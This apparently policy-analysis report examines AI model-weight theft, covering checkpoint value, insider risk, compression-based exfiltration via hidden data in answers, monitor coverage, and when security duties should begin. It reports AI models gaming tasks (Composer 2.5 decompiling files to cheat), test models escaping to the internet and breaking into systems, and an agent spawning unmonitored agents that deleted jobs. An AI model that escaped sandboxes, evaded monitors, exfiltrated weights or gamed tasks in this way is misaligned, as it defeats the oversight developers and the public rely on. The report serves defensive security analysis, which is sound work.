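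A thief does not have to finish the original pretraining, however. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) branched a single 200-billion-token run at 14 points and lowered the learning rate over only five billion tokens in each branch. A thief could do the same with a stolen checkpoint and go straight to post-training, though the base model would be weaker than a fully pretrained one.

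Published projects give some idea of how much computing later training takes. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists a project that used about 76,000 chip-hours to train Meta's Llama 70B on another 200 billion tokens, mainly to improve its command of Southeast Asian languages. Training Apertus, a model of the same size, from scratch took about six million chip-hours. Chinese chips can do such work too. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes retraining all the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 128 of Huawei's Ascend chips.

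Reinforcement learning also needs computing power to score the model's attempts at tasks. *Thomson* (2026) used 32 Nvidia B200 chips to run another model as a judge throughout each reinforcement learning stage.

Much of the training data is public. Ettinger and colleagues released nine trillion tokens of cleaned pretraining text, together with the data and code for the later stages. A thief could use these, but the model they were used to train was well below the frontier. Good tasks for reinforcement learning are harder to obtain. According to *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2, and the newer model learned to cheat at some of them. In one case it decompiled Java files to reconstruct code it was supposed to write.

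Lack of skill may be the greatest obstacle for a group that has never trained a large model. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) started reinforcement learning from three versions of a 30-billion-weight model, trained on the same examples 1, 8 and 16 times. The runs that started from the first and last versions eventually collapsed. The researchers knew which version to choose because they had tracked the model's success rate and answer length, a record that a thief with a single checkpoint would not have.

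### The share of training a thief saves

If pretraining takes a fraction *p* of all the computing used to train a model, and a thief copies the model when a fraction *x* of pretraining is complete, the thief saves *px* of the total. This assumes that the thief finishes the model as efficiently as the developer would have.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the model to longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. Pretraining therefore took 95.6% of the 2.788 million total. A thief who copied the model halfway through pretraining would have saved 48% of the chip-hours, and finishing the training would have cost about $2.9 million at the report's price of $2 per chip-hour. Copying it at the end of pretraining would have saved nearly 96% and left $248,000 of training to pay for.

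The second figure is low partly because DeepSeek trained V3 on reasoning from its separate R1 models, and the total excludes the cost of those models. Post-training has also grown since 2024. Post-training the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 took about nine of 56 days on 1,024 chips, including repeated runs to find good settings. At $2 per chip-hour, those nine days cost about $440,000.

Cursor's models are an example of much heavier later training. The company built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion weights. Moonshot described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership (quoted in Willison, 2026). A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from Kimi K2.5 (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, 2026). handyai (2026) reports in *Model Drop* that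 Cursor's own training made up 85% of the total for Composer 2.5, which was built on the same checkpoint.

| Finished model | Share saved by a copy taken halfway through the base model's training | Share saved by a copy of the complete base model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48% | 96% |
| Composer 2 | 12.5% | 25% |
| Composer 2.5 | 7.5% | 15% |

Cursor avoided the same amount of pretraining both times. The percentages fell because its own training grew from three times that amount to nearly six, not because the base model became less valuable. When this much training follows pretraining, the best time to steal a model is also later. A thief who copied Composer 2 halfway through Cursor's part of the training would have avoided about 62% of the total training.

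### Whether an unfinished model is worth stealing

The case against stealing an early checkpoint is that much of a modern model's ability comes from later training. The How2Bench scores support this, as does the large gap in ability between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which had about the same pretraining loss. A rival can also download a base model for free, as Cursor did with one that has a trillion weights, and Moonshot has since released stronger ones. A stolen base model is worth the trouble only if it is clearly better than the best one available for download.

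The case for stealing an unfinished model is that a capable rival already has its own post-training methods and mainly lacks the computing power for pretraining. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports reasoning comparable to GPT-5's, but attributes the model's narrower world knowledge to less training compute than leading closed models had, and proposes more pretraining to fix this. Cursor is also now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. A company skilled at post-training would have little reason to pay for that if any adequate base model would do, though Cursor may also want to stop depending on Moonshot.

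Whether a rival can make up for an early checkpoint with more reinforcement learning is partly an empirical matter. Shen and colleagues trained small models, with up to one billion weights, on human chess games, and then used reinforcement learning to teach them chess puzzles. Their results fit the formula

*R* = *f*(*L*) + *g* log₁₀(*C*/*C*₀)

where *R* is the success rate on the first attempt, *L* is the pretraining loss, *C* is the computing spent on reinforcement learning and *C*₀ is a fixed reference amount. The term *f*(*L*) rises as the loss falls, and *g* is the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. Models with more pretraining had a higher *f*(*L*) and generally a higher *g*, so they did better and also improved faster.

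Suppose a finished base model would score ten percentage points higher than an early checkpoint after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds five points to the early checkpoint's score. The thief would need 100 times as much reinforcement learning to catch up, which could easily cost more than the missing pretraining.

Bansal and colleagues got better results from early checkpoints. Their model, which also had one billion weights, had been trained on only four billion of its planned 50 billion tokens. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy on grade-school maths from about 2% to about 18%. By ten billion tokens, reinforcement learning alone did as well as the standard sequence of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. But some runs from the earliest checkpoints did not improve, and the gains were smaller on competition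 problems. Adding maths to the pretraining data increased those gains much more than making the model four times larger.

Both results suggest that early reinforcement learning can teach a narrow, fairly easy skill, while harder skills depend on what the model learned in pretraining. Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern in a maths model with one billion weights. In Cursor's tests on a model with 30 billion weights, a lower loss also predicted better reinforcement learning. Nobody has published such a comparison for a frontier model.

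An unfinished checkpoint is of little use to a criminal group, which could download a finished open model instead. It would be more useful to a rival that is short of chips but strong in post-training, provided the stolen base model is well ahead of the open ones. The rival could also choose whether to train the model to refuse any requests. It would be taking a risk, since nobody may yet have measured how capable the checkpoint could become with further training.

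The thief must also finish training quickly to gain a lead. If the developer will release the finished model in *W* months and the thief needs *m* months to complete a stolen checkpoint, the thief has a working version *W* − *m* months before release. For example, when release is four months away and the work takes three months, the lead is one month. The thief also needs time to learn how the unfamiliar model behaves. A thief who takes longer than the developer gets no head start and saves only the cost of pretraining.

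### What a series of checkpoints reveals

Final weights reveal little about how a developer trained them. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that they would give a thief little research insight, because they don't contain the developer's algorithmic secrets. A model trained on the company's internal documents would be an exception, because it might repeat those secrets when asked.

A series of checkpoints reveals more than the final weights alone, because the difference between two checkpoints is the sum of all the updates made between them. A drop in the size of these changes would show roughly when the developer lowered the learning rate. A sudden gain in one skill would suggest that the developer had added new data. A rival could also compare the model just before and just after reinforcement learning to see what that stage contributed and decide whether to copy it.

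Researchers already make this kind of comparison with open models. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses 37 early checkpoints of an OLMo 2 model, saved every 1,000 steps, to find when particular features appeared in it. The main experiments, which also covered a larger model, took about six hours on Apple hardware. The step numbers of the published Olmo 3 checkpoints also show that the developers divided the run into three successive stages of about 1.4 million, 48,000 and 12,000 steps.

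A rival that knows when a skill appeared would still have to learn from other files or from people which documents produced it, how to build the reinforcement learning tasks and which experiments failed. A long series of checkpoints also takes up a lot of storage, since ten 16-bit checkpoints of a trillion-weight model total 20 terabytes.

The smallest part of a checkpoint for resuming training may be the most revealing. Alongside the weights and optimiser data, Tao and colleagues save the run's settings, a list of its training data, its position in that data, and recent losses and gradient sizes. These additional items take up less than 0.04 gibibytes (about 43 megabytes) and could be transferred in under six minutes at one megabit per second. The list doesn't contain the training data itself, but the settings could spare a rival some of the repeated runs that developers need to find good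 settings.

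## Where unreleased models are exposed inside and around a company

Many people and machines can access an unreleased model even though it has no ordinary customers. Some can copy the weights, while others can only send the model requests and read its answers.

### Where people and machines can reach a model

Customers have limited access to a public model, through accounts that the developer can filter, monitor and close. People inside the company and at its partners usually have broader access.

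| Place | What someone there could take | How the path is wider than a customer's |
|---|---|---|
| Training clusters | Weights, training code and data | Staff and automated jobs run their own programs next to the weights |
| Research storage | Checkpoints, old models and helpful-only versions | One break-in could expose many models |
| Internal tools | Answers | Filters and monitoring may be weaker |
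| Outside evaluators | Answers | Developers reduce safeguards so that testers can measure dangerous skills |
| Data-labelling vendors | Answers | The vendor, not the developer, may vet the workers |
| Cloud hosts | Weights | The developer depends on another company's security |
| Early partners | Answers | Many employees of each partner may share the access |
| AI agents with company permissions | Whatever the permissions allow, possibly weights | Agents act faster than people can check |

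Cloud hosting is the one case where a public model may be more exposed than an internal one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, shows that customers could use Opus 4.6 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as Anthropic, while internal models were available only within the company. But internal models also need computing capacity, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a security blog, reports that the company expects its exposure to grow as it adds capacity from providers with uneven security.

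No company has published a full count of the people who can access its models. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers count the people who can query an internal model, retrain it or copy its weights, and that they do the same for retired models that are still highly capable. They propose that developers give these figures to regulators in confidence, because details of the defences could help a malicious insider.

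### Stolen information and borrowed access

*Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions the 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging system. The intrusion exposed private information, but no theft of weights was confirmed. Staff discussions could still help a thief, for example by revealing which of many unreleased models is best.

In 2025, a leaked access key let anyone who found it send requests to at least 52 xAI models, the security journalist Brian Krebs reported. Such a key doesn't let its holder download the weights. It is unclear from the count how many of the models were unreleased.

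Two reports describe unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, possibly the same event. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, adds that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic found no evidence that the access affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

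The other account comes from Anthropic's August risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) relays that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get an access key, which let them reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights or customer data.

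The dates suggest a single event, because Bloomberg's article appeared exactly two weeks after the model's announcement on 7 April. Both accounts also involve contractors, but one describes members of an online forum and the other workers at labelling vendors, and neither mentions the other.

In either case the intruders could have collected answers. thezvi considers distillation the most worrying use of the contractors' access. At one request every ten seconds, a single user could gather about 121,000 answers in two weeks. That is fewer than the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, and Lambert thought those exchanges would have had a negligible effect. But it is far more than the roughly 10,000 transcripts that Anthropic treats as enough for a distillation attack if they also make the student model better.

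Vendors give many people access to models. About 50,000 people used Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, and the vendors vetted them. Anthropic acknowledged that someone planning a biological attack could probably have got a job at one of these vendors. Its February risk report had not considered the platforms.

Sharing a model with early partners also widens access. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes David Lindner, a security executive, who estimated that thousands of people at about 40 partner companies could probably use Mythos Preview. Lindner concluded that China must already have breached it. His estimate is plausible, but he offered no direct evidence of a breach. Even if China had gained access through a partner, it would have the model's answers and not its weights.

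### Tests that reached the open internet

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own tests. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

The tests ran at Irregular, an outside evaluation company, on machines that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* lists the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. The earliest incident went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a wider search later found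 four evaluations, all built by the same partner, in which models had reached the internet.

The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in a cybersecurity test. Ten of 122 runs led to unauthorised actions against real targets, mostly by Mythos 5.

None of these incidents was a confirmed theft of weights. In a typical test of this kind, the model runs on the developer's servers and the test environment contains only the tools it uses, so the weights stay on those servers even if the model reaches the internet from the test environment. Anthropic now asks evaluators to block every outside connection except the one to the model, and to keep the access keys outside the environment.

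The incidents are therefore weak evidence about the security of weights, but better evidence that an environment can stay open to the internet for months unnoticed. The same mistake would be much more serious in a cluster that holds weights.

### Insiders

Employees who work with a model's weights don't need to break in to steal them. Anthropic does not claim that its ASL-3 standard, which it applies to its more dangerous models, will stop "sophisticated insiders". It defines these as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The definition doesn't require any particular skill, so an ordinary researcher with the right permissions would qualify. Anthropic added this exclusion in a May 2025 policy revision. In August 2026, the company said that no frontier developer could yet defend against such insiders or the most capable states.

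A company can reduce the risk by giving fewer people access or by requiring a second person's approval. Suppose that 200 employees can each copy the weights alone, and that each has a 0.1% chance per year of doing so for a rival or a foreign government. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 18%. Limiting access to 50 employees lowers it to about 5%. If all 200 keep their access but a theft requires two dishonest employees, the chance falls to about 1.7%.

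Those figures are illustrative, and they overstate the benefit of the approval rule, because a dishonest employee might persuade an honest colleague to approve a request, and a government that can recruit one employee might recruit two. Anthropic uses both measures. A second employee must approve access to the weights, and since April 2026 the company has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold them.

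### AI agents with employees' permissions

An AI agent that works with an employee's permissions can reach much of what the employee can. An intruder who takes over the agent, or an employee who misuses it, gets the same access. Delaney and colleagues also consider that a model might try to copy its own weights out of the company.

Anthropic's August report describes an accident that shows how such an agent could escape notice. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start more agents, which skipped the usual permission checks and were not monitored. Staff found out when one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake but has no record that could confirm it. An agent that had copied files instead might have gone unnoticed, because copying leaves the originals in place.

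Monitoring covers some agents much better than others. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, one of the company's monitors checked 25% of the important actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools. A monitor that checks a random 25% of actions has a 94% chance of checking at least one of ten suspicious actions. At 0.2%, it has an 18% chance of checking at least one of a hundred. At either rate, it must also recognise the action as suspicious. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended monitoring to most of its internal use of frontier agents.

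### Limits on outgoing data

An agent, an insider or a hacker who reaches the weights must still get them out of the company. Limiting the network's outbound rate slows the transfer. At one megabit per second, sending two terabytes takes 185 days. Anthropic limits the rate and now also blocks all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default.

These limits do nothing against someone who carries out a storage drive. They are also less effective if the thief can make the files smaller. Companies already compress models up to about fourfold to run them more cheaply. A thief can compress a model further because, unlike a company, they don't need it to work well immediately and can repair the damage later.

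In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how far model weights can be compressed. They replaced each group of weights with the closest match from a short list of patterns, then retrained the damaged model. They compared the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction in size | MMLU score after retraining |
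|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 16 (original) | None | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| 7 billion weights | 16 (original) | None | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| | 1.52 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

Brown and colleagues describe the 1.15-bit result as 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. Compressing a two-terabyte model 14-fold would cut its transfer time at one megabit per second from 185 days to 13. The small model needed only a billion tokens of retraining to recover, about 0.01% of its original training data.

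The result is less convincing for a frontier model. The larger model lost much more of its score, though it got only a twentieth of the retraining. Multiple-choice scores can also miss damage. After 14-fold compression, the small model assigned, on average, about a third less probability than before to the correct next word-fragment in ordinary web text. Brown and colleagues suggest that a 70-billion-weight model might shrink 160-fold, but they based this only on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and did not test whether the model still worked.

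They also estimated how long a theft from a public service might take. Their example is a model of 1.8 trillion weights, or 3.6 terabytes, on a service with 100 million daily users. The thief already controls the server but must hide the data in ordinary answers to accounts under the thief's control. The time in days is

*T* = *M* / (*k* × *E* × *N* × *s*)

where *M* is the model's size in bits, *k* is the reduction from compression, *E* is the number of bits each account receives per day, *N* is the number of accounts and *s* is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. With 200,000 accounts and a share of one tenth, their assumptions give these times:

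| What each account receives per day | Without compression | With 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

If the defenders have a 0.1% chance of noticing each day, a thief limited to text would succeed 83% of the time with compression and 0.2% without it. At 1% a day, the success rate with compression falls to 15%. The real chance of detection would probably rise as the thief sent more data, which the calculation doesn't account for. The 32-fold compression is also slightly more than the level at which the small model lost eight points.

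The kind of output a service produces matters as much as the compression. A service that produces video sends out so much data that a limit on total traffic barely slows a thief. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that generate images and sound, so that only text has to leave the language model's servers.

### Defences in the weights themselves

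Brown and colleagues also tested three ways of changing the weights to protect them. Extra training to make a model harder to compress would lengthen a transfer of its weights by only 3–10%, so a 13-day transfer would take at most a little over 14 days.

Another defence regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces copied at different times don't fit together. The researchers could make a single layer usable again with little effort, but recovering a whole model was much harder. The defence might slow down a thief who has to copy the model in pieces over a long period.

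The researchers favour a hidden watermark that records where and when the developer made each copy of the model. It would help investigators work out which copy a thief took, but it would not prevent the theft. Adding it takes about a tenth of a second per layer. The watermark survived retraining on 1.2 million tokens, but that is less than a hundredth of a percent of a typical training run and about an 800th of what the thief would use to repair the compressed model. The researchers did not test deliberate attempts to remove it.

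### Are internal models easier to steal?

Delaney and colleagues judge that an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one. Bearman, who co-wrote that earlier paper, argues in *Closing the AI Security Gap* that companies protect their most dangerous internal models too weakly. The two positions are compatible because Bearman's argument is about whether the protection matches the harm a theft could do, rather than the chance of theft.

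Suppose a public model has a 2% chance of being stolen each year and its theft would do 100 units of harm. An internal model has a 1% chance, but its theft would do 400 units of harm. The expected harm per year is two units for the public model and four for the internal one, so the internal model needs better protection even though it is already harder to steal.

The compression study supports Delaney and colleagues on one route, hiding the compressed weights in ordinary text answers. If 5,000 employees used an internal model and a thief controlled ten of their accounts, theft by this route would take more than 10,000 years. Even if agents made each account produce a thousand times as much text, it would take about ten years. An internal model also needs fewer cloud hosts.

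Delaney and colleagues' view is less convincing for training clusters and research storage. Researchers have to move large checkpoints between machines, so it is harder to enforce a strict limit on traffic and easier to disguise a theft. A company may also keep variants that nobody has tested for dangerous abilities, so it may not know which files need the most protection. Public models have research copies too, but the copies of an unreleased model are in more active use. The view is therefore most convincing for an outside hacker who attacks the servers that answer requests, and less so for an insider or a hacker who reaches the research systems.

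Bearman cites the access to Mythos Preview and several accidental disclosures as signs of poor security at Anthropic. These incidents show carelessness, but they exposed the model's answers and information, which companies guard less closely than weights. Anthropic's own statements are stronger evidence. In early April, it concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It also found errors in its security processes while developing Mythos Preview, and said the same standard of care would not be enough for more capable models.

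The incentive to steal is also growing. Anthropic expects tighter customer checks and better defences against distillation to make stealing the weights relatively more attractive. Protection that was adequate last year could therefore become inadequate even if it has no new weaknesses.

Bearman proposes "differential security", meaning stronger protection for internal models that pose more risk than the company's best public model. These models would need at least RAND's SL4, which is enough to stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups. The case for this protection is strongest for models that are clearly ahead of the public one and for those without safeguards. Many other internal models would not need it.

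### What isolation costs researchers

Stronger isolation takes staff away from other work. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy for the hardening effort it began in April. It also reassigned some researchers and paused most new product features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer. If the engineers spent two months on the effort, it took about 25 engineer-years, not counting the researchers' time or the delayed products. After the July incidents, the company also paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks.

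The delays that security adds to everyday work last longer. Anthropic's staff must log in again every hour to use privileged cloud accounts, wait for a colleague to approve access to weights, and use only approved software on their devices. On a cluster that blocks outbound traffic, researchers can't download new tools directly from the internet. If such measures take ten minutes of an eight-hour day from each of 1,000 researchers, the company loses the equivalent of 21 researchers' work, or about a week of progress per year.

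That may be a good trade. For a company with a two-month lead over its rivals, losing a week per year is worthwhile if it lowers the annual chance of losing the whole lead to theft by at least about 12 percentage points. A smaller reduction would be enough if the theft would also harm the public.

Isolation can also hinder safety work. Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models after the July incidents and resumed them only after evaluators adopted new rules. Bearman warns that security plans that ignore such drawbacks will lead to inaction, and proposes asking staff how stricter rules would affect their work before imposing them. Starting with the riskiest internal models would affect fewer people, but those may be the models researchers most want to use.

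## Whether security duties should begin in training or at release

A duty to secure a model's weights could begin when a developer plans the training run, when it starts selling the finished model, or at some point in between. If the duty begins only at release, it doesn't cover the earlier period when the weights already exist and can be stolen. Starting it before training covers that period, but developers will then pay for strong security around some models that turn out not to need it.

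### The argument for starting early

The case for an early start runs as follows:

1. Thieves can copy a model's weights as soon as they exist.
2. A model can be dangerous before its developer releases it.
3. Strong security takes a long time to build.
4. Security duties should therefore begin during training or before it.

Weights exist from the first step of training, but early checkpoints are worth little, as the OLMo 2 scores showed. Developers still need to have defences ready before the first checkpoint worth stealing exists, because an intruder who gets into a cluster early can hide there until that checkpoint appears.

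Astra was dangerous before its release. On 1 September 2026, two days before the release began, OpenAI reported that the model had built a chain of exploits that broke out of a web browser and ran commands on the computer. It had also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary account full control. A thief with the weights could have used these abilities before the release.

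However, the danger of an early theft depends on the kind of harm. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard in 2025 partly because its main biological threat involved many people using a model without safeguards. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company thought a widely effective trick for bypassing safeguards was more likely to cause this than a theft. That is reasonable unless the thief publishes the model.

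The time needed to build security depends on the level of protection. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a programme of more than 100 new controls, at a time when 5.2% of employees worked in security and related roles. Anthropic had publicly discussed one measure, requiring a second person to approve access to weights, 22 months earlier. The standard still did not cover attacks by states that specifically target the company. OpenAI added some controls for Astra within weeks, but only by stopping work that did not meet them.

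If strong security takes *B* months to build and a warning comes *L* months before the first dangerous checkpoint, the developer must either pause for *B* − *L* months or continue with weaker security. If *B* is six and there is no warning, continuing at the illustrative theft risk of 2% a month gives a thief an 11.4% chance of success before the defences are ready. Four months' warning reduces this to 4%.

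The premises therefore support a duty to prepare before a dangerous checkpoint exists. Because they do not justify the strictest security for every training run, the duty needs a trigger that identifies which runs require it.

### What could trigger the duty

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large runs, before they start | Dangerous models that took little computing | Security for large but harmless models |
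| Forecast ability | Models likely to become dangerous | Abilities that nobody expected | False alarms |
| Tests on checkpoints | Abilities that testers find or cannot rule out | Abilities that appear between tests, and versions that nobody tests | Frequent testing, and pauses if security is not ready |
| First internal use | Models that staff use, even if the company never sells them | Earlier checkpoints, and versions kept in storage | Delays before staff can use a model |
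| Release | Models on general sale | The exposure window, and every internal-only model | Almost none before release |

Training compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can calculate it in advance. At the chip speed Tao and colleagues measured, a run on 50,000 chips would pass 10²⁶ operations after about 27 days. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, uses 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk.

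In a December 2026 statement, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A security duty that began at 10²⁶ operations for each model would therefore have missed most of them. A threshold of 10²⁵ would presumably catch more, but Kaplan did not say how many.

Any fixed threshold also becomes less useful as training methods improve. If better methods keep halving the computing needed for a given ability every eight months, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take an eighth as many in two years. Lawmakers could partly solve this by applying the duty to companies instead of individual models. A company that had trained one model above the threshold would then have to assess all its later models, however little computing they took.

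Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) tried to solve the same problem with "effective compute", which counts better methods as well as more operations. Doubling both computing and efficiency, for example, counts as a fourfold increase. The policy required a full round of tests after a fourfold increase or after six months of accumulated improvements in post-training and other techniques. But the company called the measurement of effective compute an open research question, and a model's effective compute could grow almost fourfold between rounds.

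Test results are often inconclusive. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it said that its models passed most of its quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

Security duties that begin only once a model is proven to have dangerous capabilities will often begin too late. OpenAI tightened Astra's security when it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, 25 days before it announced that the model had them. If it had waited for confirmation, an intruder would have had those 25 days to attack weaker defences.

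Developers can prepare security even earlier if they act on forecasts of a model's risk. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did not need ASL-3 protection, Anthropic decided to prepare that protection for its next leading model without knowing whether it would be necessary. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*, a short Bloomberg item, that OpenAI likewise began in December 2025 to assume that new models could pose a "High" risk. The weakness of forecasts is that developers make them, and a developer in a hurry has reason to underestimate the risk.

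First internal use is easier to date, and starting security duties then would cover models used only internally, such as Anthropic's Model 2. But it is too late to be the only trigger, because a developer can have a powerful model before staff start using it. Anthropic, for example, had a powerful checkpoint of Mythos Preview before it gave staff access.

The triggers work better together than alone. A compute threshold can determine which companies must make forecasts, and a worrying forecast can trigger the security work. The strictest controls can apply once tests fail to rule out a dangerous ability. First internal use can be the final deadline for assessing any model the earlier checks missed.

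### What company policies require

Anthropic's 2025 policy applied to models still in training. If a model needed ASL-3 security that was not yet in place, the company could store the weights on an isolated network that met the standard. If no interim measure was good enough, it would delete them. It would also pause the training of any other model that was at least as capable. Training could resume once the required weight security was in place, even if the safeguards against misuse were unfinished.

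The policy thus required security for training a model and misuse safeguards for using it. Its main gap was the ASL-4 standard against theft by states, which Anthropic expected its most dangerous future models to need but left largely undefined.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unconditional pause from its policy. Version 3.4, from July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

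| Ability of the model | Anthropic's own security plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to create new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
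| Automating or dramatically speeding up the work of top research teams | Ambitious security research, and central logs of all critical AI development | Security roughly at SL4, and controls on even the most privileged insiders |

Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally, so it advocates and works towards SL4 but has not promised to reach it before training a particular model. It does promise to delay development in some circumstances, including when it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

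Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of automated research or dangerous misbehaviour than those it has already analysed in public. Outsiders can learn from this analysis that a riskier model exists, but the rule does not require Anthropic to protect the weights better.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous ability. A model at the High level needs suitable security controls while OpenAI is developing it, and safeguards against misuse before deployment. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. Bearman quotes another provision that extends this rule to models OpenAI forecasts will reach the Critical level.

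The framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's analysis, noted that the company had not specified them when it published the rule. When Astra triggered the rule, OpenAI paused the activities that fell short of its new controls and let others continue. It did not publish a complete Critical standard, so outsiders could not judge whether it had met its own condition for continuing.

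OpenAI began rewriting the framework that month. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the document dated back to 2023. Astra's new protections included checkpoint encryption, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Encryption helps if a thief copies stored files but cannot get the keys, though it does less against an intruder on a machine that has already decrypted the weights to run the model.

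OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides the company's safeguards into those for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The research safeguards centre on isolated test environments, which keep a model from getting out, but a thief who enters through an employee's account may bypass them.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also treats weight security differently from safeguards against misuse. If a model reaches a dangerous level of ability in biology or cyberattacks, for example, the company must secure the weights before developing the model further and reduce the risk of misuse before deploying it externally. For misuse risks, the framework recommends a new "Security Level 2+", according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the document. This level consists of RAND's SL2 plus measures against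 insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

Google DeepMind can accept less than the recommended level if it judges its security adequate, for example because it matches the protection of similar models elsewhere. If every company reasoned this way, they could all stay at the same low level. Its framework also guarantees a full assessment of dangerous abilities only before a new model's first external deployment, so a model used only internally might never get the assessment that would trigger stronger security. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies security measures before models reach its thresholds, which reduces this problem, but the statement does not specify them.

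Vague commitments are common in such policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework combining the best commitment on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have avoided much of the vagueness by adopting commitments that others had already written. The scores predate the 2026 revisions. They also measure written commitments, so a company with good security and a vague policy would score badly.

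### What the laws require

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which have nearly identical texts, mainly require developers to describe their security plans, a much weaker duty than securing weights. Both laws require developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. SB 53 specifically requires them to describe how they protect the weights of unreleased models.

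Delaney and colleagues point out that developers must follow their published plans, but that neither law sets a minimum standard for those plans. A company could comply by describing modest security and then providing it. The laws also require developers to review whether their safeguards are adequate when they decide to release a frontier model or use it extensively inside the company. That review happens before release but may come after months of training.

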